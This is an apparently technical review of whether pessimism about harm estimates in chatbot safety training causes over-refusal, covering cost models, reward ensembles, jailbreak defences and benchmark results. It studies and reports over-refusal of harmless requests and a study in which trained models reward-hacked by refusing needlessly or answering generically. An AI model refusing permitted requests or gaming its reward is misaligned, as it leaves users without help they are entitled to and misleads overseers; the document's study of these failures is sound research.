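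A chatbot that only answers or refuses can mostly avoid this dispute. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) proves that with two options, any counterfactual loss that adds up separate terms for each possible outcome gives the same ranking as some ordinary loss, so plain values for B, H and R are enough. With a third option, such as a partial answer, the two kinds of loss can disagree. For example, a designer might want an extra penalty for refusing when a partial answer would have been harmless.

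### How the baseline sets the level of caution

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so even unlimited data cannot show how many people a treatment harms. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) calculates the range of values this number could take and chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with a baseline.

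Suppose 60% of patients survive without treatment and 75% survive with it. The treatment might harm nobody, or it might kill up to 25% of patients who would have lived. If killing a patient is twice as bad as saving one is good, the net value of treating is 0.15 minus the share harmed, so it lies between −0.10 and 0.15. The decision depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Survival needed to justify treatment | Decision at 75% |
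|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 80% | do not treat |
| Best policy if the share harmed were known | 73% | treat |
| Always treat | 60% | treat |

The data and the weights are the same in every row. Treating risks a loss of 0.10 relative to never treating, while not treating risks missing a gain of 0.15 relative to always treating. Comparing both risks, as in the middle row, leads to treatment because 0.15 is larger. In a simulated example, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a policy with the never-treat baseline was overly cautious and withheld treatment in many cases where a policy based on the true share would have given it. A chatbot whose baseline is refusing everything would have a similar bias toward caution.

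They also applied the method to 5,735 intensive care patients, some of whom had a diagnostic catheter inserted into the pulmonary artery. Using the catheter on almost nobody could fail to help up to 25% of patients, while using it on almost everyone could harm up to 30%. A policy that weighted harm and benefit equally could fail to help just over 18% and harm up to 6%.

### When optimization selects the errors

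Defenders of pessimism reply that the optimizer's curse biases even neutral estimates. Suppose that every version of an answer has a 0.12 chance of causing harm, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. With a cutoff of 0.10, a single version passes about 25% of the time. If the system generates 100 versions and keeps the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages 0.045, and that version almost always passes.

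Adding about 0.075 to the lowest of the 100 estimates would make it accurate on average. This margin corrects a bias, so it does not count the concern about harm twice. It should grow with the number of candidates and be zero when there is only one. The argument therefore supports pessimism under heavy optimization but not when judging a single response. Even under optimization, a designer who knew the size of the errors could correct the estimates and keep the neutral rule. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because it moves the policy towards responses whose errors nobody has measured.

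People can select errors too. Tetenov models drug approval as a game in which companies know more about their drugs than the regulator does and choose which ones to test. A strict threshold makes sense here because it discourages companies from testing bad drugs in the hope of a lucky result. It works if a bad drug's chance of approval is lower than the ratio of the trial's cost to the profit from approval, a ratio Tetenov estimates at 14.9% for a typical drug. A user seeking a harmful answer from a chatbot can rephrase the request with almost no effort, so a threshold strict enough to deter such users would make the chatbot refuse nearly everything. Limits on repeated attempts might work better because they make it harder to keep trying.

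### Poorly known probabilities and guarantees

Another defence is that some probabilities are too poorly known to average over. This defence does not depend on selection, so it also applies to a single decision. Nichols and Zeckhauser reply with an example of two chemicals. Chemical A gives 1 in 10,000 people cancer for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of giving cancer to 1 in 1,000. A regulator who uses upper bounds prefers A, although B's average risk is 1 in 20,000, half of A's.

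The reply works only if the 95% is trustworthy. If B's chance of being harmless could be as low as 80%, its average risk could be as high as 1 in 5,000, twice that of A. Someone with no basis for choosing a number in that range cannot settle the question by averaging. But relying on the worst case has problems too. Tetenov notes that a regulator who always chooses the option with the best worst-case outcome would never approve a new treatment. A chatbot that followed this rule could refuse every request it was unsure about. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) add that when decisions repeat, a poorly known risk is preferable to a well-known one with the same average, because experience can show that the poorly known risk is lower than that average.

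The clearest reason to use a margin even for a single decision is to guarantee that harm stays within a limit with high confidence. If a policy's estimated harm is exactly at the limit, any underestimate means the true harm exceeds it, so a high-confidence constraint needs a margin even without any search over policies.

A developer with such a limit does not also need to increase the weight on harm, because a stricter limit already acts as a heavier weight. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that limiting the share of patients harmed is closely related to choosing a ratio between the weights on harm and benefit, at least when the baseline is to treat everyone or nobody.

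## Does pessimism about harm cause over-refusal?

Harm pessimism in effect lowers the harm limit for each response according to how uncertain its harm estimate is. It can therefore rule out a harmless answer only because the estimate is uncertain, as it may have done with the cautious answer in the earlier four-candidate example when k, the margin in standard deviations, was 2.

Pessimism about harm causes over-refusal in a trained chatbot only if harm estimates are unusually uncertain for harmless requests that look dangerous, and if the chatbot responds to a lower limit by refusing instead of giving a safer answer. Over-refusal can also occur at k = 0 for other reasons, such as a cost model that classifies harmless text as harmful.

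A direct test would train the same chatbot with several values of k and count how many harmless requests each version refuses. It would also need a version with the same margin for every response, because a uniform margin only makes the limit stricter. The closest experiments instead vary the reward for refusing, the cost model, the training updates or the safeguards around a finished model. Comparisons of existing models show only correlations between outcomes. HC-RLHF trains with a margin, but its evaluation does not include an over-refusal rate.

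### Paying a model to refuse

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer or refuse questions about images. A larger model had labelled each request as benign, ambiguous (low or medium risk) or risky. One reward, R1, depended mainly on this label and whether the model refused. Another, R2, changed those scores and added up to 3 points for using the words of a reference response. The table omits that bonus and some small terms for length and repetition.

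| Request | R1, refuse | R1, answer | R2, refuse | R2, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

R1 therefore scores refusing an ambiguous request 1.5 points higher than answering it, whatever the image shows. R2 scores answering 0.35 points higher than refusing. The word bonus usually widens that gap, because the reference response to an ambiguous request is an answer with a short safety note.

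Refusals were more common when the test included ambiguous requests, especially under R1. The main measure was the hacking rate, the share of responses that a judge model classed as exploiting the reward. This rate includes generic or irrelevant answers as well as needless refusals, so it is only a rough guide to over-refusal.

| Model size | Reward | Hacking rate, clear-cut requests only | Hacking rate, ambiguous requests added |
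|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | R1 | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 2 billion | R2 | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion | R1 | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| 4 billion | R2 | 16.6% | 19.9% |

R2 lowered the rate by 17 to 19 points, but its treatment of ambiguous requests explains little of this. The improvement was almost as large for models trained and tested only on clear-cut requests, where the ambiguous scores never applied. For those requests, refusing has the higher expected reward under R1 once the chance that a request is risky exceeds 33%. The cutoff under R2 without its word bonus is nearly the same, at 36%. The bonus, which a stock refusal to a benign request can seldom earn, probably explains most of the improvement. Reversing the ambiguous scores may have helped the 4-billion-parameter model, where adding ambiguous requests raised the rate by 3.3 points under R2 and by 6.1 under R1.

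A more extreme reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the request, and deducted a point for most other responses. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on this reward with one algorithm responded worse than before to 86% of benign requests. A strong enough incentive to refuse clearly causes over-refusal. R1 resembles harm pessimism because it encourages refusal when a request is doubtful, but its bonus is the same for every ambiguous request, however uncertain the harm.

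### Adding caution to a finished model

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. They ran six small open models with and without each defence, so the differences come from the defence. The prompts came from XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words. The most effective defence against unsafe requests was Self-Defend, in which the model examines a request before answering it.

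| Model | Unsafe requests accepted, without → with Self-Defend | Safe requests fully refused, without → with Self-Defend |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% → 8.5% | 6.8% → 21.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% → 0.0% | 6.4% → 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% → 1.5% | 4.8% → 17.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% → 1.0% | 0.4% → 80.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.5% → 2.0% | 0.8% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% → 0.5% | 8.0% → 52.4% |

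Self-Defend caused over-refusal in all six models, though the amount varied widely. Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-Mini accepted similar shares of unsafe requests, both with and without the defence, but with it Mistral-7B refused more than twice as many safe ones.

Another defence, the perplexity filter, comes closer to caution about the unfamiliar because it rejects prompts to which a language model assigns low probability. It raised the full refusal rate on ordinary user requests from 1.6–2.8% to 43–45%, but reduced acceptance of unsafe XSTest requests by at most 3.5 percentage points. XSTest understates the benefit of these filters, which mainly target attacks containing strings of nonsense characters. An ensemble's uncertainty about harm may be a better guide to what to refuse than unusual wording, but it could also cause over-refusal if it mostly reflects how unusual a response is.

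Some defences made both errors worse. Retokenization, which splits the words of a prompt into unusual pieces, raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's acceptance of unsafe requests from 18.1% to 33.2% and its full refusals of safe ones from 6.8% to 18.3%. A model can also refuse more because it interprets prompts less accurately, so a rise in refusals is not always a sign of more caution.

### When the cost model misreads safe text

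Even with no margin, a cost model can rule out a harmless answer by scoring it too high. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) report that the cost model from Safe RLHF often did this when a response contained words such as "dangerous" or "unethical". In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock, and the response is that it takes a lockpick and the character should call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model, which counts scores above zero as unsafe, gave this response 0.80. It also gave 0.70 to a refusal that warned that social engineering was dangerous and unethical. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, whose scores run from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe, gave these responses 0.05 and 0.35.

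They blame the training method as well as the trigger words. When annotators compare two safe responses, they must call one more harmful, which raises its harm score. Five responses provide five safe-or-unsafe labels but ten comparisons, and 20 responses provide 20 labels but 190 comparisons. The comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response above zero, where it counts as unsafe. This tends to happen but doesn't have to, because a flexible enough model could rank all the safe responses and still keep them below zero.

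Pandit and colleagues trained their cost model on labels alone, using 2,500 examples, some of them safe responses with sensitive words. They also replaced the adjustable weight on harm with a fixed one that applies only above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C] - \tau\big)$$

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and some policy meets the limit, the best policy exceeds it by at most R_max/λ. The penalty for a larger excess would outweigh any possible gain in reward. Making a policy more cautious has no benefit once it is within the limit.

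The team then used a policy trained with each method to answer 1,000 prompts, scored the responses with both cost models, and had experts review them.

| Responses from | Cost model | Scored safe | Of those, safe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 (91.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 (90.8%) |
| Pandit and colleagues | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 (94.3%) |
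| Pandit and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues | 898 | 842 (93.8%) |

The older cost model was far stricter, but the responses it labelled safe were hardly more likely to be safe. It correctly labelled at most 86 of at least 714 safe responses in the first set, or about 12%. This is much worse than the 86% agreement with safety labels that Dai and colleagues measured on their own data. The new prompts, which include role-play and disguised harmful requests, may explain part of the gap.

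On XSTest's 450 prompts, the older cost model scored 0.07 (where 1 is perfect) on Safe RLHF's responses and 0.32 on the new policy's. The new cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96. But the policies differed much less. Human reviewers found that Safe RLHF's policy responded correctly to 221 of the 250 safe prompts and the new policy to 225, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 200 unsafe prompts, the counts were 179 and 191.

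One reason may be that the older cost model also penalised refusals. An error that raises every score by a similar amount does not in itself make refusing more attractive. Scoring errors cause over-refusal only if they penalise answers more than refusals, or if they push answers past a fixed limit. These tests document the cost model's bias well, but give little evidence that it caused much over-refusal in the trained policy.

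The new labels are strict in a different way, because Pandit and colleagues marked any information that could assist wrongdoing as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. A cost model that learned these labels perfectly would still penalise some useful answers to legitimate questions, even with no uncertainty about the answers' content.

### Over-refusal despite correct labels

Models can also over-refuse when every training example is correct. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn directly from example responses, with no cost model. The examples included refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

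Their explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which each example changes the model's parameters. Refusals are repetitive, so the gradients from harmful requests point in similar directions and reinforce one another. For a harmless but alarming request x, define the model's preference for refusing as

$$m = \log P(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log P(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

A small training step of size η on harmful examples, whose average gradient is g, changes this preference by approximately

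$$\eta\,\big(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}\big)\cdot g$$

where g_refuse and g_help are the gradients that would teach the model to refuse x or to answer it. If g overlaps more with g_refuse, learning to refuse harmful requests also makes the model more likely to refuse x. Suppose each step raises m by 0.004. After 500 steps, m has risen by 2 and the odds of refusing have grown about sevenfold, unless training on harmless examples offsets the change. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful gradients did overlap more with g_refuse. The model's internal representations of harmful requests and harmless but alarming ones were distinct in its middle layers but increasingly overlapped in later ones.

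Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL, trains the model on harmless requests that sound alarming and removes the directions typical of harmful examples from those updates. It also trains the model to separate its representations of the two kinds of request. The table shows how often models answered held-out prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

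| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gradient change only | Full GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.5% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 62.3% | 58.1% | 66.0% | 70.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning with correct examples produced most of the improvement in the two Llama models, but it made Gemma refuse slightly more. GOAL helped all three models without lowering their scores on JailbreakBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests. The experiment is not a clean test of the explanation, because GOAL changes only the updates on harmless requests, and the gradients from harmful examples still push the model towards refusing. All three models are also old.

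None of this over-refusal required a margin for uncertainty, but a margin could add to it if requests that the model represents similarly to harmful ones also get more uncertain harm estimates.

### Correlations across models

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and found that those that rejected more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. The rank correlation between rejection rates on toxic prompts and on about 1,000 hard but harmless prompts was 0.89. This measure runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the models. On the full set of 80,000 harmless prompts, an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. Newer models generally refused less.

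Later studies found almost no link. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models. A trade-off would appear as a negative correlation, because models that refuse more would comply less with harmful requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models controlling a simulated hospital robot and found a rank correlation of −0.099, not statistically significant.

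The correlation of −0.032 depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which refused 40.7% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench results is about −0.38. A rank correlation, which Cui and colleagues used, is about −0.3 even with Airavata included. This suggests a moderate trade-off, though still far weaker than the one in the older study.

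The choice of prompts probably explains much of the remaining difference. Cui and colleagues had a language model write toxic prompts and then rewrite them as harmless ones. They used three models to check the rewrites and added those that failed to the toxic set, so some harmful and harmless prompts are very similar. The hard set contains only prompts that several leading models had refused. It therefore concentrates on requests near the point where models switch from answering to refusing, and a slightly more cautious model will refuse many more of them. Some may also be harmful prompts that the check missed. Refusing those would be correct but would count as over-refusal, which would strengthen the correlation.

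Nakao and Takemoto instead rewrote each of their 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, to replace the harmful action with one that clearly helped patients. Even a fairly cautious model has little reason to refuse the rewritten instructions, and 44 of the 72 models refused fewer than 10% of them.

A calculation shows how this can hide a trade-off. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. With a threshold of 1, the model answers 16% of harmful requests and refuses 16% of harmless ones. If the threshold drops to 0.5, these rates become 7% and 31%. Refusals rise from 50% to 69% for borderline harmless requests with an average score of 1, but only from 0.1% to 0.6% for plainly harmless ones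 with an average of −2.

Models also differ in how well they recognise harm. A weaker model, whose scores for harmful requests average only 1, refuses 31% of harmless requests and answers 31% of harmful ones at a threshold of 0.5. Across these three models, the correlation between the two error rates is only 0.14, even though lowering the better model's threshold reduces one error and increases the other. A weak correlation across models therefore doesn't mean that a model can be made more cautious without refusing more harmless requests.

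Nakao and Takemoto's results within model families fit this explanation. Safer versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions, with a rank correlation of −0.893 among seven Claude models and −0.821 among seven Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 25.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 46.3%, compared with an average of 11.9% for all 72 models. These rates are for robot control, mostly with extended reasoning switched off, so they may differ from rates in conversation. Seven models is also a small sample, and developers usually change much more than caution between versions.

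Measurement adds further noise. Al Hasan and Biswas scored responses with two judge models. The judges' estimates of over-refusal had a correlation of 0.99 across models and benchmarks, but their estimates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.36, mostly because they disagreed about responses that combined a disclaimer with some help. Over-refusal rates also vary by model and benchmark. Airavata refused only 1.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Teuken, a European model, refused 11.1% of XSTest's but 4.6% of OR-Bench's.

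Some models had low rates of both errors. Qwen2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones. Even if reducing one error increases the other at a fixed level of ability, a model with better judgement could still reduce both.

### A partial answer as a third option

A stricter harm limit forces a refusal only if the chatbot has no safer way to help. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI gave its GPT-5 model more options. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline while offering reasons and alternatives. For safety-related prompts, the training reward is

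$$r = h \times s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severely unsafe response earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it does not help. The helpfulness score counts useful alternatives as well as direct answers.

Safe-completion training uses no margin for uncertainty, but an invented example shows how the extra option would change a margin's effect. In the example, a designer lowers the safety score by k standard deviations and multiplies the result by helpfulness.

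| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward, k = 0 | Reward, k = 1 | Reward, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.3 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| General answer | 0.7 | 0.95 ± 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer | 1.0 | 0.80 ± 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With k = 2, a chatbot that can only answer in detail or refuse will refuse. If it can also give a general answer, it will do that instead, so the user loses the detail but still gets some help.

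To test safe-completion training, OpenAI took two models that differed only in their safety training and compared their responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its safety failures were less severe. Helpfulness scores covered only responses graded safe, so the two models' averages may be based on somewhat different prompts.

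Safe completions can still withhold information from people with legitimate reasons to ask. In one example, a user asked for the electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier o3 model answered in full when the request was worded neutrally, but refused when the wording was more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications even with the neutral wording, and instead offered safety standards, a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. If the user was preparing a licensed fireworks display, GPT-5 partially over-refused where o3 did not, and a count of complete refusals would miss this.

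*ALTSTEER* (2026) has a narrower aim. It doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. This could make over-refusals less unhelpful to users without making them less frequent.

### Resolving the doubt before answering

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, try to improve how a model chooses whether to refuse. They argue that safety-trained models often use their reasoning to justify a refusal they would have given anyway. Their model, SEAR-1.5B, learns to explore harmful interpretations of a request in its reasoning and then give a safe answer.

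On harmful prompts, the reasoning earns a reward for being harmful, capped at 0.3 to discourage excess, and the answer earns a reward for being safe. On harmless prompts, the whole response earns a reward for helpfulness. When Kim and Kumar added the two rewards for harmful prompts into one score for the whole response, the reasoning became more and more harmful and the answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Training worked better when each reward applied only to its own part of the response.

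Each model's score was the quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the squares) of the rate at which it resisted attacks and the rate at which it answered harmless but alarming prompts. SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained with a reward for the final outcome alone and 0.909 for TARS-7B, a larger model from earlier work. Rates of 100% and 85% give almost the same score as two rates of 93%, so the improvement from 0.892 to 0.930 is not a measure of how much over-refusal fell.

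Harm pessimism accepts the uncertainty and adds a penalty for it, while Kim and Kumar's method tries to reduce the uncertainty by working out what the request could mean. This could help when the wording is ambiguous, but more reasoning may not resolve uncertainty that comes from missing facts about the user or from a cost model trained on too little data.

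## Can uncertainty estimates find overlooked harms?

Harm pessimism gives up some useful answers in the hope of catching harms that the cost model underestimates. It catches such a harm only if the estimate is uncertain as well as too low. With a harm limit τ, the raised estimate excludes a response when

$$\bar C + k\,\sigma_C > \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sigma_C > \frac{\tau - \bar C}{k}$$

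Suppose the limit is 1.0 and a dangerous response has an average estimate of 0.4. With k = 2, the ensemble's standard deviation has to be above 0.3 to exclude the response. If the members nearly agree and the standard deviation is only 0.05, k would have to exceed 12. A k that large would also exclude a harmless answer with an average estimate of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

Most evidence on whether ensembles disagree where their predictions are wrong comes from reward models. It is also relevant to cost models, because developers train both on the same kind of comparisons.

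### Errors that whole ensembles share

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting parameters and the sample of text they learned from. The team then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The five members of an ensemble could therefore differ in their pretraining seeds, or only in their fine-tuning seeds, as in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues.

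The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article. On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more once a system selected responses for high reward. On the first two tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses among 16 candidates more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to score each other's top-ranked responses too highly.

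Ensembles exploited these differences with some success. In one test, reward models picked the best of several Reddit summaries, and a still larger reward model compared each pick with the starting policy's summary. Among the largest models used for picking, a single model's picks won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds. Averaging the models' scores usually worked about as well as rules that penalise disagreement, so most of the gain came from averaging rather than pessimism. The ensembles helped little on news summaries.

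In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. But the larger reward model used for evaluation was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, showed more overoptimization.

Some errors persisted in every ensemble. In the human comparisons for the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training, about half of the policy's answers contained them, whether it was trained with the ensemble or with any of three of its five individual members. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer specific statements is less likely to contradict the article.

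Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A cost ensemble could fail in the same way. If most of the harmless responses in its training data were polite, every member might learn to associate politeness with low harm, and they would all then give a polite but dangerous answer a low harm score.

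### Agreement as evidence

A simple model of errors shows how misleading disagreement can be. Suppose each of J models makes a shared error with variance V_shared and an independent error with variance V_own. Afrin and Shihab show that

$$\text{variance of the average's error} = V_{\text{shared}} + \frac{V_{\text{own}}}{J} \qquad\quad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,V_{\text{own}}$$

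In an ensemble of five models with V_shared = 4 and V_own = 1, the average score has a typical error of about 2.0, but the models' scores spread by only about 0.9. With V_shared = 0 and V_own = 5, the typical error is 1.0 and the spread is 2.0. The second ensemble has about half the typical error, but a rule that penalises disagreement would treat it as less reliable.

An ensemble's scores can't show whether its models are correct or all make the same error. If five models all give a response 8, its true value might be 8, or it might be 3 with every model overrating it by 5. Finding out which requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human labels or a program that checks the answer.

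Reward models can share errors that come from the language model they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma, and found systematic differences in values between the families. These differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Combining reward models from different families should therefore make some shared errors visible.

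Combining judges from different model families does not remove all errors in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the average judgement of four models from different families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. This was not a test of pessimism, because one of the four judges was the model in training and the reward included no penalty for disagreement. But a penalty would have helped only if the judges disagreed about the wrong answers.

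Afrin and Shihab compared pessimistic rules with averaging, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Judging each answer by its lowest score, or applying an uncertainty penalty, gave 10.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model that wrote the answers was weak, so few problems had a correct candidate. Using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points. In a separate test, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the other four.

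*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* treats the members of an ensemble as draws from a distribution, such as repeated training runs, and shows how averaging more of them improves the reward. Averaging cancels errors that vary between runs, but it can't remove an error that every run makes, however many runs are included.

### Uncertainty as a warning sign in navigation

*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested whether uncertainty predicts danger in a simulated robot task. The robot crosses a 10-metre square with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones, and senses distances with a laser scanner. At each step, a planner simulates 50 sequences of actions in a learned model of the world. It picks the sequence with the lowest total of final distance to the goal, λ times a risk signal, and a small penalty for effort.

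One risk signal was the learned model's uncertainty about what would happen next. The others were the smallest distance to an obstacle, the predicted time until a collision, and the output of a small network trained on records of past collisions. The table shows the share of 200 drives that ended in a collision.

| Weight λ on risk | Model uncertainty | Collision network | Smallest distance | Time to collision |
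|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% | 11% |

The uncertainty penalty did not reduce collisions and may have increased them. Collisions rose from 26% to 34%, which is 16 more in 200 drives, and the rise could be partly due to chance.

Uncertainty was a poor guide to hazards because it correlated only weakly with closeness to an obstacle (0.108 overall). The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles. Near moving ones it was −0.06, because the model could predict a moving obstacle's path well once the robot had seen it. Avoiding uncertainty pushed the robot out of open but unfamiliar areas and towards predictable hazards.

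Most of Wang's control experiments concern a different claim, that a more accurate world model does not produce better plans. Among three single models, the largest prediction error was twice the smallest, but the robot performed about equally well with each. The same was true with other planners and with image-like input. With 16 times as much training data, one model's error fell by 70%, but its collision rate barely changed. In a pendulum task with no collisions, an eightfold difference in error made no significant difference. None of these experiments varied the uncertainty penalty. In a more relevant check, Wang rescaled the uncertainty signal by up to 50% in either direction, and collisions still rose with λ.

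The result has limits. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better when a system can observe everything relevant and small changes in action have small effects. The penalty also measured uncertainty about the robot's next state, whereas harm pessimism uses uncertainty about the harm estimate. The successful signals all relied on someone having already identified collisions as the harm. The distance signal directly measures closeness to a collision, and the network learned from labelled collisions, so they would not have detected a danger that nobody had thought to measure.

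Wang extends the conclusion to language models by analogy, without testing it on them. The randomness of a language model's next word corresponds to the robot's uncertainty, and labels for harmful or false statements correspond to collisions. The practical advice is to check any proposed risk signal against real outcomes before using it. Developers could check a cost ensemble by collecting responses that the cost model scores as safe, having people label them, and testing whether the ensemble's models disagree more about the harmful ones. If they do not, raising k will mostly remove harmless answers.

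### Rare harms

A harm can escape a limit on average cost because it is rare, even if the cost model scores it correctly. RAD, short for risk-sensitive alignment via dominance, is the method from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that compares whole distributions of cost. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of a policy's responses do not exceed, so that only the worst tenth cost more than Q(0.9). Chittepu and colleagues require

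$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

where Q_ref describes the reference policy, Q_π the new one, w(q) sets the importance of each part of the distribution, and κ is the required improvement.

The choice of w matters because the formula counts any part of the distribution that gets worse as zero. Suppose the reference policy's four equally likely costs are −2, 0, 2 and 20, and the new policy's are −12, −10, −8 and 30. With equal weights, the improvement is (10 + 10 + 10 + 0)/4 = 7.5, even though the worst response is more harmful. With all the weight on the worst quarter, the improvement is zero and the new policy fails.

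In training, the policy generates responses, the cost model scores them, and each response earns a bonus for every point of the distribution that its cost does not exceed. If only the worst tenth has any weight, all responses with costs below Q(0.9), the 90th percentile, earn the same bonus. The bonus then provides no incentive to make a typical response safer.

Chittepu and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters three times for each of seven choices of w. The earlier results were for the version that counts only the worst tenth. The table adds the other six, with the share of responses that the cost model scored as safe and GPT-4o-mini's verdicts comparing each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench.

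| Weights | Scored safe | HarmBench wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Near one high quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst tenth only | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Rising linearly | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Insurance-pricing formula | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |

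Safe RLHF gave safe responses 93% of the time. Five of the seven versions did better, and five won more HarmBench comparisons than they lost, but they were not the same five. Some of the leads are smaller than the variation between training runs. The power weights have the clearest advantage on HarmBench, with a lead of about 10 points and a variation of 2 to 3 points between runs.

RAD cannot reveal a harm that the cost model scores as safe. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the cost model scores them −5 because they sound careful. These responses rank among the safest in the learned distribution and earn the full bonus. If training made them five times as common, the learned distribution could improve at every point. Reweighting the costs only changes how strongly training counts harms that the cost model already detects.

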